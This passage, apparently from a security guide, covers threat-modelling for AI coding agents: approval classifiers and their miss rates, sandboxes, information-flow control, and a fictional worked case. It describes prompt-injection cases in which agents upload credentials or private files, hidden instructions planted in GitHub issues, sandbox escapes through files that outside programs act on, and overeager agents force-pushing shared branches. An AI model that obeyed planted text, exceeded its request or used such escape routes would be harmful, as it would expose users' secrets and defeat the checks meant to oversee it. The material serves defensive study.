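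An approver can catch only the commands that reach it. Even in auto mode, a narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`, lets its command run without review, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

Reading approval prompts carefully also seems to be a separate habit from reading code carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

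Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of what changed in a file, were more careful about destructive commands and sensitive files.

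Another survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), asked 107 practitioners about permissions. It found that 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, so they can't show how many dangerous commands these people would catch.

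Approval prompts can also omit information that an attentive user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of those 105, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effects on files.

### A planted command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic directly tested attention to permission prompts by hiring 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then checked what auto mode's classifier would have done with the same commands.

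| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Using the testers as a second check would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who clicked fastest may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the poor result, since testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on.

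In this artificial setting, testers had no files of their own to lose, which could have made them less careful than developers at work, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. With a single planted command, each person gave only one yes-or-no result. Anthropic was also studying a product that it was about to make the default. Its announcement doesn't report how many different dangerous commands Anthropic used, or how often the classifier would have blocked the harmless commands in the same sessions. That rate matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent.

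People did much better in a study with shorter sessions and clearer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The 34 who approved every action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. The simulation had only 18 actions, each described in plain language, and seven of them went beyond the task. A developer sees far more prompts, and a far smaller share of them are dangerous.

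Another 44 participants saw only the actions that a model had selected for approval. The model referred all seven excessive actions to them, and they approved 46 per cent. Some of these approvals may have reflected what participants wanted, since most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight. But the result shows that a classifier can let through much more when it asks the user than when it blocks actions itself.

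Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could account for some of the gap. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

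### How often the classifier is wrong

Auto mode's classifier has two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower stage rechecks whatever the filter flags. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that the filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of real overeager actions. Adding the slower stage cut the unnecessary blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent.

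The table gives error rates for the complete classifier. The intervals for Anthropic's figures are calculated from the published rates and sample sizes, assuming the cases are independent.

| Test | Error | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, March 2026 | Blocked | 0.4% | 0.3 to 0.5% |
| 52 real overeager actions, March 2026 | Missed | 17% | 9 to 30% |
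| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data, March 2026 | Missed | 5.7% | 4 to 7% |
| 1,053 planted commands, August 2026 | Missed | 11.0% | 9 to 13% |

The miss rate for overeager actions is the figure most relevant to accidents, and also the least certain. The classifier missed about nine of 52 such actions, or 17 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval (Wilson) runs from about 9 to 30 per cent, so the classifier might miss as few as one in eleven or almost one in three.

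The interval doesn't account for bias in how Anthropic collected the cases. They came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier also tends to miss those, its true miss rate is higher. The March figures are also for a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default is now Sonnet 5.

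Miss rates are much higher in harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as one to cancel stale jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 81.0 per cent of the resulting unauthorised actions, including 70.3 per cent of those that the classifier reviewed. Ji and colleagues stress that their figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side on purpose. A developer who often gives vague instructions about shared resources should still expect more misses than Anthropic's figure suggests.

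Ambiguity also explains many of the misses in Anthropic's own data. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't authorised a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

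Developers can reduce the ambiguity by naming the exact branch, job or file they want changed. The classifier also enforces a stated limit such as "don't push", but the limit can disappear when the harness condenses a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

Refusals are not good evidence that the classifier is catching dangerous actions. Anthropic cites the payroll company Gusto, where about 10 per cent of sessions included a refusal, as evidence that auto mode was "doing real work". But a classifier that wrongly refused 0.4 per cent of harmless actions would produce about the same rate in sessions of 26 harmless actions. Someone would have to read the refused actions to know how many were dangerous.

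### Approving effects instead of text

*Shall We Approve?* addresses the assumption that the approver understands what a command will do. Its system, Caper, runs each command first and judges the result:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the command there with the network disabled, records what the command does, and withholds the output from the agent.
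3. It condenses the record into a short report of the files changed, the secrets read, the connections attempted and the output produced.
4. A language model compares the report with the developer's request.
5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`. The command also deletes three tables, though its name doesn't suggest this. Claude Code's auto mode allowed it. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

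Wu, Chen and colleagues evaluated Caper on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 development tasks, each with a specific harm that can occur, such as a leaked credential. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command starts a tool that deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each YoloFS-Ext task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe version is always a mistake.

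| Approver | SABER tasks that ended in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Caper's 7.8 per cent, measured on 102 tasks, has a 95 per cent interval of 4.0 to 14.7 per cent, well below the interval for auto mode. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the comparison doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it. They also designed YoloFS-Ext around harm that the command's text doesn't reveal, which favours a system that observes effects.

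A comparison within Caper gives better evidence that the report itself helps. Without the report, the same approver let 17.6 per cent of the YoloFS-Ext tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe twins. Both figures were lower when it had the report of observed effects. When a model instead predicted the effects from the command and the project's files, only 3.9 per cent of tasks ended in harm, but the approver still blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe twins, so predictions did not help it recognise safe commands as observations did.

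Caper takes about three seconds to judge a typical command, roughly as long as its approver takes without the report. Running the command in the sandbox adds about half a second. Caper also prevents some legitimate work. On SABER, the agent safely completed 48.6 per cent of tasks with Caper and 57.4 per cent without any approver.

Restoring a snapshot undoes only changes to the container's files. It can't undo sending a password to another server, posting a public comment, pushing to GitHub or changing a remote database, so Caper disables the network during the trial run. The approver can see that a command tried to contact a server, but not what the server would have done. The approver therefore has to decide whether to allow a deployment, or a `gh` command that posts a comment, without seeing its most important effect.

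One trial run also can't show what a program will do later or under different conditions. Wu, Chen and colleagues didn't test Caper against an attacker who adapts to it, and they recommend adding sandboxing and human review for high-stakes actions. On a laptop, this kind of approval is best for builds, tests and unfamiliar scripts, whose most important effects are on local files.

### When a person should still decide

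Anthropic's evidence favours the classifier for routine commands. Willison agrees that it is better than asking people to approve one action after another, but points out that it still missed 11 per cent of the planted commands.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and in March it wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such systems. This is consistent with the tester study, which measured people clicking through many routine prompts. None of these studies tested an engineer who reviews one production migration a week, knows the database and has time to read the script. Such a person may do much better than 13.6 per cent.

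It is most sensible to let the classifier handle routine commands and save the developer's attention for a few important ones. In Claude Code, a rule can require a prompt before chosen commands even in auto mode. The rule matches the command as written, so, like a denylist, it can miss other commands that do the same thing. A developer should also ask to see the affected files or database rows before approving, because reading the prompt carefully doesn't help if it leaves out the command's effects.

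### Recording approval in the register

Approval belongs in the control column of the assumption register, with its miss rate and the source of that rate. A row for a production database might look like this.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The agent changes the production database only when the developer has asked for that change |
| Who could make it false | Anyone whose text the agent reads; the agent itself, through a mistake or overeagerness |
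| Is untrusted text enough? | Yes |
| Consequence | Customers' data is lost or corrupted |
| Control | Auto mode's classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions (95% interval 9 to 30%; Anthropic, March 2026); a prompt before every migration, for which no miss rate is known |
| Test | In a disposable project with a dummy database, give the agent nearby tasks and count the unauthorised changes that get through; repeat after each change of model or harness; compare the command log with what the developer requested |

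The miss rate should come from the test most like the threat. For an agent that might send out private code, the 5.7 per cent for synthetic exfiltration is a closer match than the 0 of 720 for planted instructions, which mostly reflects how well the models resisted those instructions. A team that relies on people to approve routine commands should also enter a miss rate for those people. If the team hasn't measured one, 86 per cent is a cautious starting point.

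A developer's own test can show whether the gate works at all, but it will rarely be large enough to replace the published rate. Even if the gate stops all 20 of 20 independent attempts, the true miss rate could be as high as 14 per cent. Keeping a log is just as important, because without one the developer may never learn about a miss. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that only 20 per cent of the developers they surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions.

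The risk depends on the number of attempts as well as the miss rate. If the classifier has a 17 per cent chance of missing each dangerous command, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one of four is 1 − 0.83⁴, or about 53 per cent. Approval makes losing the database less likely but no less serious. Since a single missed command could be enough, the row also needs a control that works after a wrong approval, such as keeping the production password off the laptop.

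## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Keeping a production password off the laptop protects it even if the agent obeys a hostile instruction and the approval gate lets the command through. Security engineers call this kind of control containment. To plan it, a developer assumes the agent has already followed a hostile instruction and works out which limits would still hold.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The employee had supplied the instructions, so a classifier that compares actions with the user's request had no mismatch to detect. Newer models resist planted text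 better, but that may not help when the text arrives as the user's own request. Blocking the outgoing connection or making the credentials file unreadable would have prevented the leak.

### File, process and network limits

Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS, or bubblewrap on Linux. The harness starts the shell inside the sandbox, and every program the shell starts has the same limits. An approval gate depends on a prediction of what `pytest` will do, whereas the operating system checks each file and connection as `pytest` tries to open it. The mismatches Li found between checkers and shells therefore don't weaken these limits, provided the command runs inside the sandbox.

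The table gives the defaults in Anthropic's documentation.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Writing outside the workspace, a temporary directory and any folders the developer has added | Damage to project files; reading almost anything on the computer, including credential files |
| Processes | Escaping the limits by starting another program | Requests to services already running outside the sandbox, if the command can reach them |
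| Network | Connecting to hosts that nobody has approved | Sending data to an approved host |

On Linux, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each host name against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty. Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent, because many commands no longer needed individual approval.

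Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, not the harness's own file tools, local MCP servers or hooks (commands that the harness runs at set moments). If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the developer has set `failIfUnavailable`. The agent can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and an allow rule that matches the command approves the retry without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns these retries off.

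A developer can test the sandbox by asking the agent to create a file in the home directory and declining any retry. Typing the command at Claude Code's own shell prompt does not test the sandbox, because commands entered there usually run outside it.

### What a sandbox assumes

A sandbox adds its own rows to the assumption register.

| Assumption | What could make it false | Is untrusted text enough? |
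|---|---|---|
| The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the limits correctly | A flaw in the kernel | Only if such a flaw exists and the agent runs code that exploits it |
| The rules cover every dangerous route | A file location, local service or system feature that the rules omit | Yes |
| Permitted network destinations cannot carry data out | A site that accepts uploads, comments or messages | Yes |
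| No program outside the sandbox acts on files the agent wrote | An editor or build tool that runs something it finds in the project | Yes |

The first assumption is probably the safest of the four. Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products has been dependable, and that the part that failed was a proxy Anthropic wrote. A developer who wants more protection can use a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, whereas an ordinary container shares the host's.

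That proxy failed because the third assumption was false. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so the proxy allowed that address. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the workspace could supply hidden instructions along with the key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was approved. Anthropic's new proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

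Anthropic now suggests thinking of an allowed domain as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain permits everything that can be done through it. For each allowed domain, a developer should ask what a stranger with an account there could receive. Claude Code's proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default, so a program in the sandbox may be able to disguise a request to a forbidden domain as a request to an allowed one.

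The fourth assumption is easy to miss because the agent can break it without breaking any of the sandbox's rules. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven ways that researchers at the security company Pillar found to get past the boundaries of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In four of them, the agent wrote a file inside the project, where it had permission to write, and a program outside the sandbox later acted on the file. Code editors routinely act on project files when they look for the project's Python interpreter, check its Git status and load its tasks, all with the developer's full permissions.

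The other three findings involved a sandbox that blocked only what its developers had thought to forbid, a command the harness trusted by name, and a privileged background service the agent could reach. Cohen and colleagues list five of the seven as fixed. Google downgraded the two in Antigravity because it considered them difficult to exploit. Pillar has a commercial interest in these findings, since it sells a product that monitors these hand-offs between agents and other programs, but the fixes are good evidence that the problem was real.

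Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to many of the files involved, including Git hooks and editor settings. This protection depends on the second assumption, that the rules are complete. Anthropic also publishes a separate sandbox runtime that can enclose the whole harness. On Linux, the runtime lists the protected files only when it starts, so it doesn't cover a repository that the agent clones later. Anthropic advises reviewing everything the agent could write to after an unattended session. This review is best done before opening the project in an editor on the main machine.

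### How GitHub isolates its agents

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which entered public preview in June according to GitHub (2026), applies containment to more than the shell. GitHub's design assumes that the agent will misbehave, so it keeps credentials away from the agent and delays its writes:

1. The agent runs in its own container with read-only permissions. It can reach the internet only through a firewall with a list of allowed domains.
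2. Separate containers hold the credentials. One adds the key for the language model to the agent's requests, and another, the MCP gateway, handles logins to external tools. The agent can use these services but can't read the keys.
3. When the agent tries to open an issue or post a comment, a component called safe outputs stores the request. Nothing changes on GitHub yet.
4. After the agent has finished, fixed rules check the stored requests. They discard types of action that the workflow doesn't permit, limit the number of the rest, and remove secrets and unwanted links.
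5. A second model, running in a job that cannot write to GitHub, looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds any, the workflow stops.
6. Separate jobs carry out the approved writes, each with only the permissions it needs.

The agent still needs compilers and other tools, and installing a second set in its container would take more work and network access. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to the build server's files and puts empty directories over the parts it shouldn't see.

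Hostile code in the container may still be able to use keys it can't read. GitHub warns that its model proxy does not check which program inside the container sent a request. Staging can also fail to stop a leak, because a permitted write can contain private data. InfoQ reports that the GitLost leak was an ordinary public comment. Rules that look for passwords and suspicious links would not recognise confidential prose.

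### What a developer can reproduce on a laptop

A developer can get much of this isolation without a build server. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares the options.

| Option | What runs inside the boundary | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox | Shell commands and the programs they start | File tools, hooks and MCP servers stay outside |
| Sandbox runtime | The whole Claude Code process | It is a beta release, and the developer has to list the files and hosts it needs |
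| Dev container | The development environment | It requires Docker and more setup, and normally shares the host's kernel |
| Virtual machine | A complete operating system | It takes the most work to set up |

All four still send the prompts and the files the agent reads to the model's provider.

To keep tokens from the agent, Claude Code can give a sandboxed command a placeholder and have the proxy insert the real token only in requests to chosen hosts. This requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic. On Linux, a placeholder can also stand in for a login that gh has saved in a plain text file. On macOS, the sandbox blocks that file, so gh cannot use the login. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials, so the developer has to name every file and variable to protect.

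Staged writes need no special software. The developer can give the agent a read-only GitHub token, have it save a proposed comment as a text file, and post the comment after reading it. The developer can also review code changes as plain text, then push them from a clean copy of the project. This takes a few minutes each time and works only if the developer reads what the agent wrote.

Compatibility is likely to cause more trouble. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and gh may fail to verify secure connections on macOS. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers can't connect because they ignore the proxy. Anthropic's documented remedy is to exclude such tools from the sandbox, which gives them the developer's full access again. If an excluded tool follows instructions in a project file, as `docker compose` does, the agent can edit the file and then run the tool outside the sandbox.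 Each exclusion therefore needs its own row in the register.

Stronger isolation can also make problems harder to diagnose. In the first version of Cowork, the agent itself ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help fix it. Companies also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

### Labels for secrecy and trustworthiness

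A sandbox applies the same rules throughout a session, but the risk of a request depends on what the agent has already read. Asking a public website for a software version is harmless at first. After the agent has read private code and a stranger's instructions, the same kind of request could leak that code. Blocking the website would prevent the leak but also stop the harmless requests.

Information-flow control, the model behind GitHub's integrity filtering, can change an agent's permissions based on what the agent has read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) uses a label that marks each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it, which can be everyone.

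When an agent combines several pieces of data, the result is trusted only if every piece is trusted, and its permitted readers are only those who may read every piece. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one file, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. With T for trusted, U for untrusted, and *A* and *B* for the two sets of readers, the rule for combining a trusted file with an untrusted one is:

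(T, *A*) ⊔ (U, *B*) = (U, *A* ∩ *B*)

The symbol ⊔ means "combined with", and *A* ∩ *B* contains the people in both sets. The agent's context has a label of this kind too, and it can only become more restrictive as the agent reads more.

Two rules use these labels:

- **Acting:** the agent may take a consequential action only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted.
- **Sending:** the agent may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

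The accuracy of labels depends on the software that assigns them, so GitHub Next relies on components designed to interpret data from each source. The GitHub component, for instance, can distinguish a collaborator's review comment from a merged commit.

### One command before and after a stranger's text

Kim and colleagues built FLOWSH to apply these rules to shell commands. Their policy blocks a network request only if it fails both rules. An agent may therefore send data to an outside server if the agent's context is trusted, even if the data is private, or if the server is allowed to read everything involved.

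Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a private web application crashes. The settings label the project's files as trusted and readable only by the team, and the installed programs as trusted and public. At three points in the session, the agent proposes `npm view express version`, which looks up the latest version of the Express library in the public npm registry.

| What the agent has read | Label of its context | What happens to the command |
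|---|---|---|
| The developer's request | Trusted, public | It runs |
| The request and the private source code | Trusted, team only | It runs, because no untrusted text could have influenced it |
| The request, the code and a stranger's bug report | Untrusted, team only | FLOWSH blocks the request until the developer approves it, because the registry may not read the team's code |

The command string is the same each time, so an allow rule would treat all three cases alike. The request looks harmless, but a misled agent could put private data in the package name it looks up. Like integrity filtering, FLOWSH doesn't analyze the report's wording, so a harmless report triggers the same prompt. If the source code were public, the command would run in all three cases.

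The policy also allows private data to leave when the context is trusted, so it doesn't stop an overeager agent from leaking data by itself. Kim and colleagues note that a stricter policy could prevent this, but with more prompts.

A long session can easily end up labelled both untrusted and secret, and then almost every request needs approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) acknowledges that an agent's label can quickly become too restrictive. Costa and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context. A second model with no tools reads the text and returns an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. An attacker can still influence that answer but can't use it to pass on new instructions.

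### How FLOWSH watches a command

Costa and colleagues' method suits tools with predictable effects, such as one that sends an email. The effects of shell commands are much harder to predict, so FLOWSH runs each command in a bubblewrap sandbox and observes what it does.

eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, records every file the command opens. A proxy records every server it contacts. FLOWSH adds the labels of those files and servers to the command's own label.

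FLOWSH uses a Linux feature called OverlayFS to put the command's file changes in a temporary layer. The command can read its own changes, but the real files stay as they were. When the command finishes, FLOWSH applies the changes if the policy allows them all. Otherwise it asks the user to accept or reject the whole set, because applying only some could leave the project inconsistent. FLOWSH checks network requests before sending them, since nobody can take back data that a server has received. If it blocks a request, the agent can ask for approval and try again.

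FLOWSH stores each file's labels with the file on disk. If an agent writes a script after reading an issue filed by a stranger, the script is still marked untrusted when another session opens it a week later.

### What FLOWSH achieved

Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and software tasks and on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, running each task three times. They compared it with three ordinary sandboxes: a lax one that allows everything, a standard one that resembles Claude Code's, and a strict one that blocks all file writes and most network access. A simulated approver made the correct decision every time.

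| Set-up | Office and software tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than the lax sandbox on office and software tasks, and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, but it completed 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks, respectively. The approval ratios probably overstate the reduction a developer would see, because the lax sandbox required approval for every shell command, even one that only read a file. Many harnesses already run read-only commands without a prompt.

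The researchers also built 19 attack cases, 11 that tried to overwrite a protected file and 8 that tried to send out private data, and ran them with nobody available to approve anything. Once the planted text reached the model, the simulated attacker controlled all of the model's output, so the model's own resistance played no part. The attack failed in all 40 FLOWSH runs in which the text reached the model, and succeeded in all 51 such runs with the lax sandbox. This is strong evidence that FLOWSH stops these two kinds of attack, but it doesn't cover an attacker who looks for a flaw in FLOWSH itself.

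Running without an approver reduced FLOWSH's completion rates to 58.8 per cent on the office and software tasks and 61.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench. The drop was largest on tasks that combined private data with untrusted text, where FLOWSH completed 6 of 27 runs without the approver and 21 of 27 with it. An agent that fixes a private project with help from public web pages also combines the two, so a developer would still have to answer some approval prompts.

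Real people would also make mistakes that the simulated approver didn't, as Anthropic's testers did. FLOWSH might reduce these mistakes by prompting less often. In 39 of 45 attack runs with the approver available, FLOWSH's first prompt was for the attack itself. Its prompts can also list the files and servers at risk, but Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether this helps people decide.

### FLOWSH's assumptions and limits

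FLOWSH's guarantees depend on correct labels. The test settings marked everything from package registries as trusted, which would have included a hijacked release like Axios's. FLOWSH also gives each server a single label, so it can't distinguish a maintainer's file on GitHub from a stranger's comment when a command fetches them directly.

The tracking is deliberately cautious. If a command opens a secret file, FLOWSH treats all the command's output as secret, even if the file had no effect on it. This avoids missed leaks but causes some unnecessary prompts.

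FLOWSH stops every process when its command ends, so an agent can't leave a test server running for the next command. That limit accounted for 21 of the 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs. Network traffic works only over TCP, the usual protocol for web connections. The prototype runs on Ubuntu Linux, so Mac users would presumably need a virtual machine. Each shell call took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the lax sandbox, and completed tasks took 17 to 34 per cent longer.

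The policy in these tests also let an agent with an untrusted context edit ordinary project files, because fixing a reported bug requires it, so a misled agent could still add a vulnerability to the source code. FLOWSH would mark the file as untrusted, but a compiler or editor running outside FLOWSH would ignore the label. Somebody therefore has to review the code before using it.

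## A complete threat model for one task

Maya and three colleagues maintain Tidebook, a public software library that reads tide tables. All four push to the `next` branch, which collects changes for the next release. A stranger has opened issue 212 to report that the library crashes on a table with an empty row. Maya asks the coding agent on her laptop to "fix issue 212 on the `next` branch and tidy up the commits".

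This case is fictional, and so are the numbers that describe it. Five features of the set-up matter:

- Maya logged in to gh through the browser with the default scopes. The login opens Tidebook and 40 private repositories, and Git uses it too.
- Six of those private repositories also have copies on the laptop.
- The tests run the project's own scripts and its installed packages under Maya's account.
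- Any command can contact any host on the internet.
- A classifier approves commands, and the sandbox is off.

The threat model covers this task on this laptop. Its adversaries are anyone with a GitHub account, anyone whose code the project has accepted, and anyone who wrote a package the project installs. It also covers the agent's own mistakes. It excludes flaws in the operating system, a break-in at GitHub, and misuse of data by the model's provider.

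### Data flows, assets and authors

| From | To | What moves | Why the boundary matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, through gh | The model's context | Issue 212 and its comments | Strangers' text can influence the choice of commands |
| The model | The shell, through the classifier | Proposed commands | The commands run with Maya's authority |
| The shell | Project scripts and packages | The test command | Other people's code starts under Maya's account |
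| Project scripts and packages | The model's context | Test output | Other people's code can print instructions |
| The laptop | GitHub | Commits, pull requests and comments | Private data can become public |
| The laptop | Any other host | Whatever a command sends | Nothing limits the destination |

Maya has four assets to protect: the code in the private repositories, the key that publishes new versions of Tidebook, the shared history of the repository, and the integrity of the code that Tidebook's users install. The publishing key is in a file in her home directory.

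| Text | Who can write it | How the agent should use it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Maya | Follow it |
| Issue 212 | The stranger who opened it | As a description of the bug |
| Comments on the issue | Anyone with a GitHub account | As possible evidence about the bug |
| Source files, tests and READMEs | The maintainers and past contributors | As the project's code and conventions |
| Test output | The authors of the tests and packages | As evidence about the fix |
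| Package documentation | The packages' maintainers | As advice on using the package |

Hostile issues of this kind exist outside demonstrations. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that is hidden on the formatted page but still reaches an agent. They found 43 attacks, 39 of them in issue descriptions. Attackers typically put the hidden text after a believable bug report. One issue in Google's Gemini CLI project looked like a routine report about API keys, but it contained a hidden instruction, addressed to the project's own agent by role, to expose an access token.

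When the researchers replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19 per cent of them. None worked after the researchers removed the HTML comments that hid the attack text. Maya could remove these comments with a short script before the agent reads an issue. The script would also remove the hidden markers that some projects use to coordinate their own agents, and it would not stop an attack written in visible text.

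### A register of ten assumptions

| Area | Assumption | Can a hostile issue break it? | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| gh | The agent reads no private repository during this task | Yes | The issue asks for related code from another project |
| gh | Everyone who can read the agent's posts may see everything it has read | Yes | The agent quotes private code in a public comment |
| gh | GitHub shows the correct author of each comment | No | Someone takes over an account |
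| Shell | An approved command does what the classifier expects | Yes | The issue leads the agent to a command with effects the classifier misses |
| Shell | `git` and `gh` start the programs that Maya installed | No | Someone replaces one of the programs |
| Scripts | The tests run only code that a maintainer has reviewed | Yes | The agent adds a script that the issue supplied |
| Scripts | The tests read no credentials | Yes | That script opens the publishing key |
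| Approval | The classifier blocks every action outside Maya's request | Yes | It treats "fix issue 212" as permission for whatever the issue demands |
| Approval | The agent rewrites only its own commits | Yes | The issue tells the agent to replace the branch; the agent could also do this by mistake |
| Network | The tests contact only hosts that the project needs | Yes | A script sends data to a stranger's server |

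A hostile issue can break eight of the ten, and the installed packages already break the one about reviewed code. Maya can fill in the controls and tests columns only after tracing the threats.

### Tracing three threats

A leak of private code would go through these steps:

1. The stranger hides an instruction in the issue that asks for related code from Maya's other projects.
2. gh returns the issue's full text, and the harness adds it to the context.
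3. The agent uses gh to open a private repository, which GitHub allows because the login covers it.
4. The private code enters the context.
5. The agent quotes the code in a public comment.

*GitInject* reports a similar result on a build server. An issue presented as a routine diagnostic request led an agent to publish a list of the owner's private repositories. Two other agents did not reveal their GitHub tokens when attacked through an issue. Auto mode's classifier now checks whether a destination is public, but Anthropic describes this check for pushes and pull requests, not for comments.

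The publishing key can leave the machine without entering the model's context. Suppose the issue includes a script presented as a way to reproduce the crash. The agent saves it with the tests and runs the test command. The script opens the key file and sends the key to the stranger, who can then publish a malicious version of Tidebook to all its users.

Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier to examine scripts that the agent writes and then runs, so it might catch this. It is less likely to catch the same code in an installed package, because the package's contents don't appear in the agent's tool calls.

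The third threat needs no attacker. Maya wants the agent to combine its own small commits into one, but the agent rewrites the recent history of `next`, including her colleagues' commits. GitHub rejects an ordinary push because the local and remote histories no longer match. The agent then force-pushes, which removes her colleagues' commits from the branch.

The only data flows are Maya's request to the model and the agent's commands to GitHub. GitHub's *About protected branches* warns that a force push can remove commits that other people have built on and corrupt their pull requests. Anthropic's default rules block force pushes that overwrite history, except pushes to the session's working branch. Here the working branch is also the shared branch, so the classifier might wrongly apply the exception.

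### Ranking the threats

Suppose Maya runs 500 agent sessions a year. The table multiplies an invented chance per session by an invented loss in days of work.

| Threat | Chance per session | Expected events a year | Loss per event | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code reaches a public comment | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 200 days | 10 days |
| A project script steals the publishing key | 1 in 20,000 | 0.025 | 300 days | 7.5 days |
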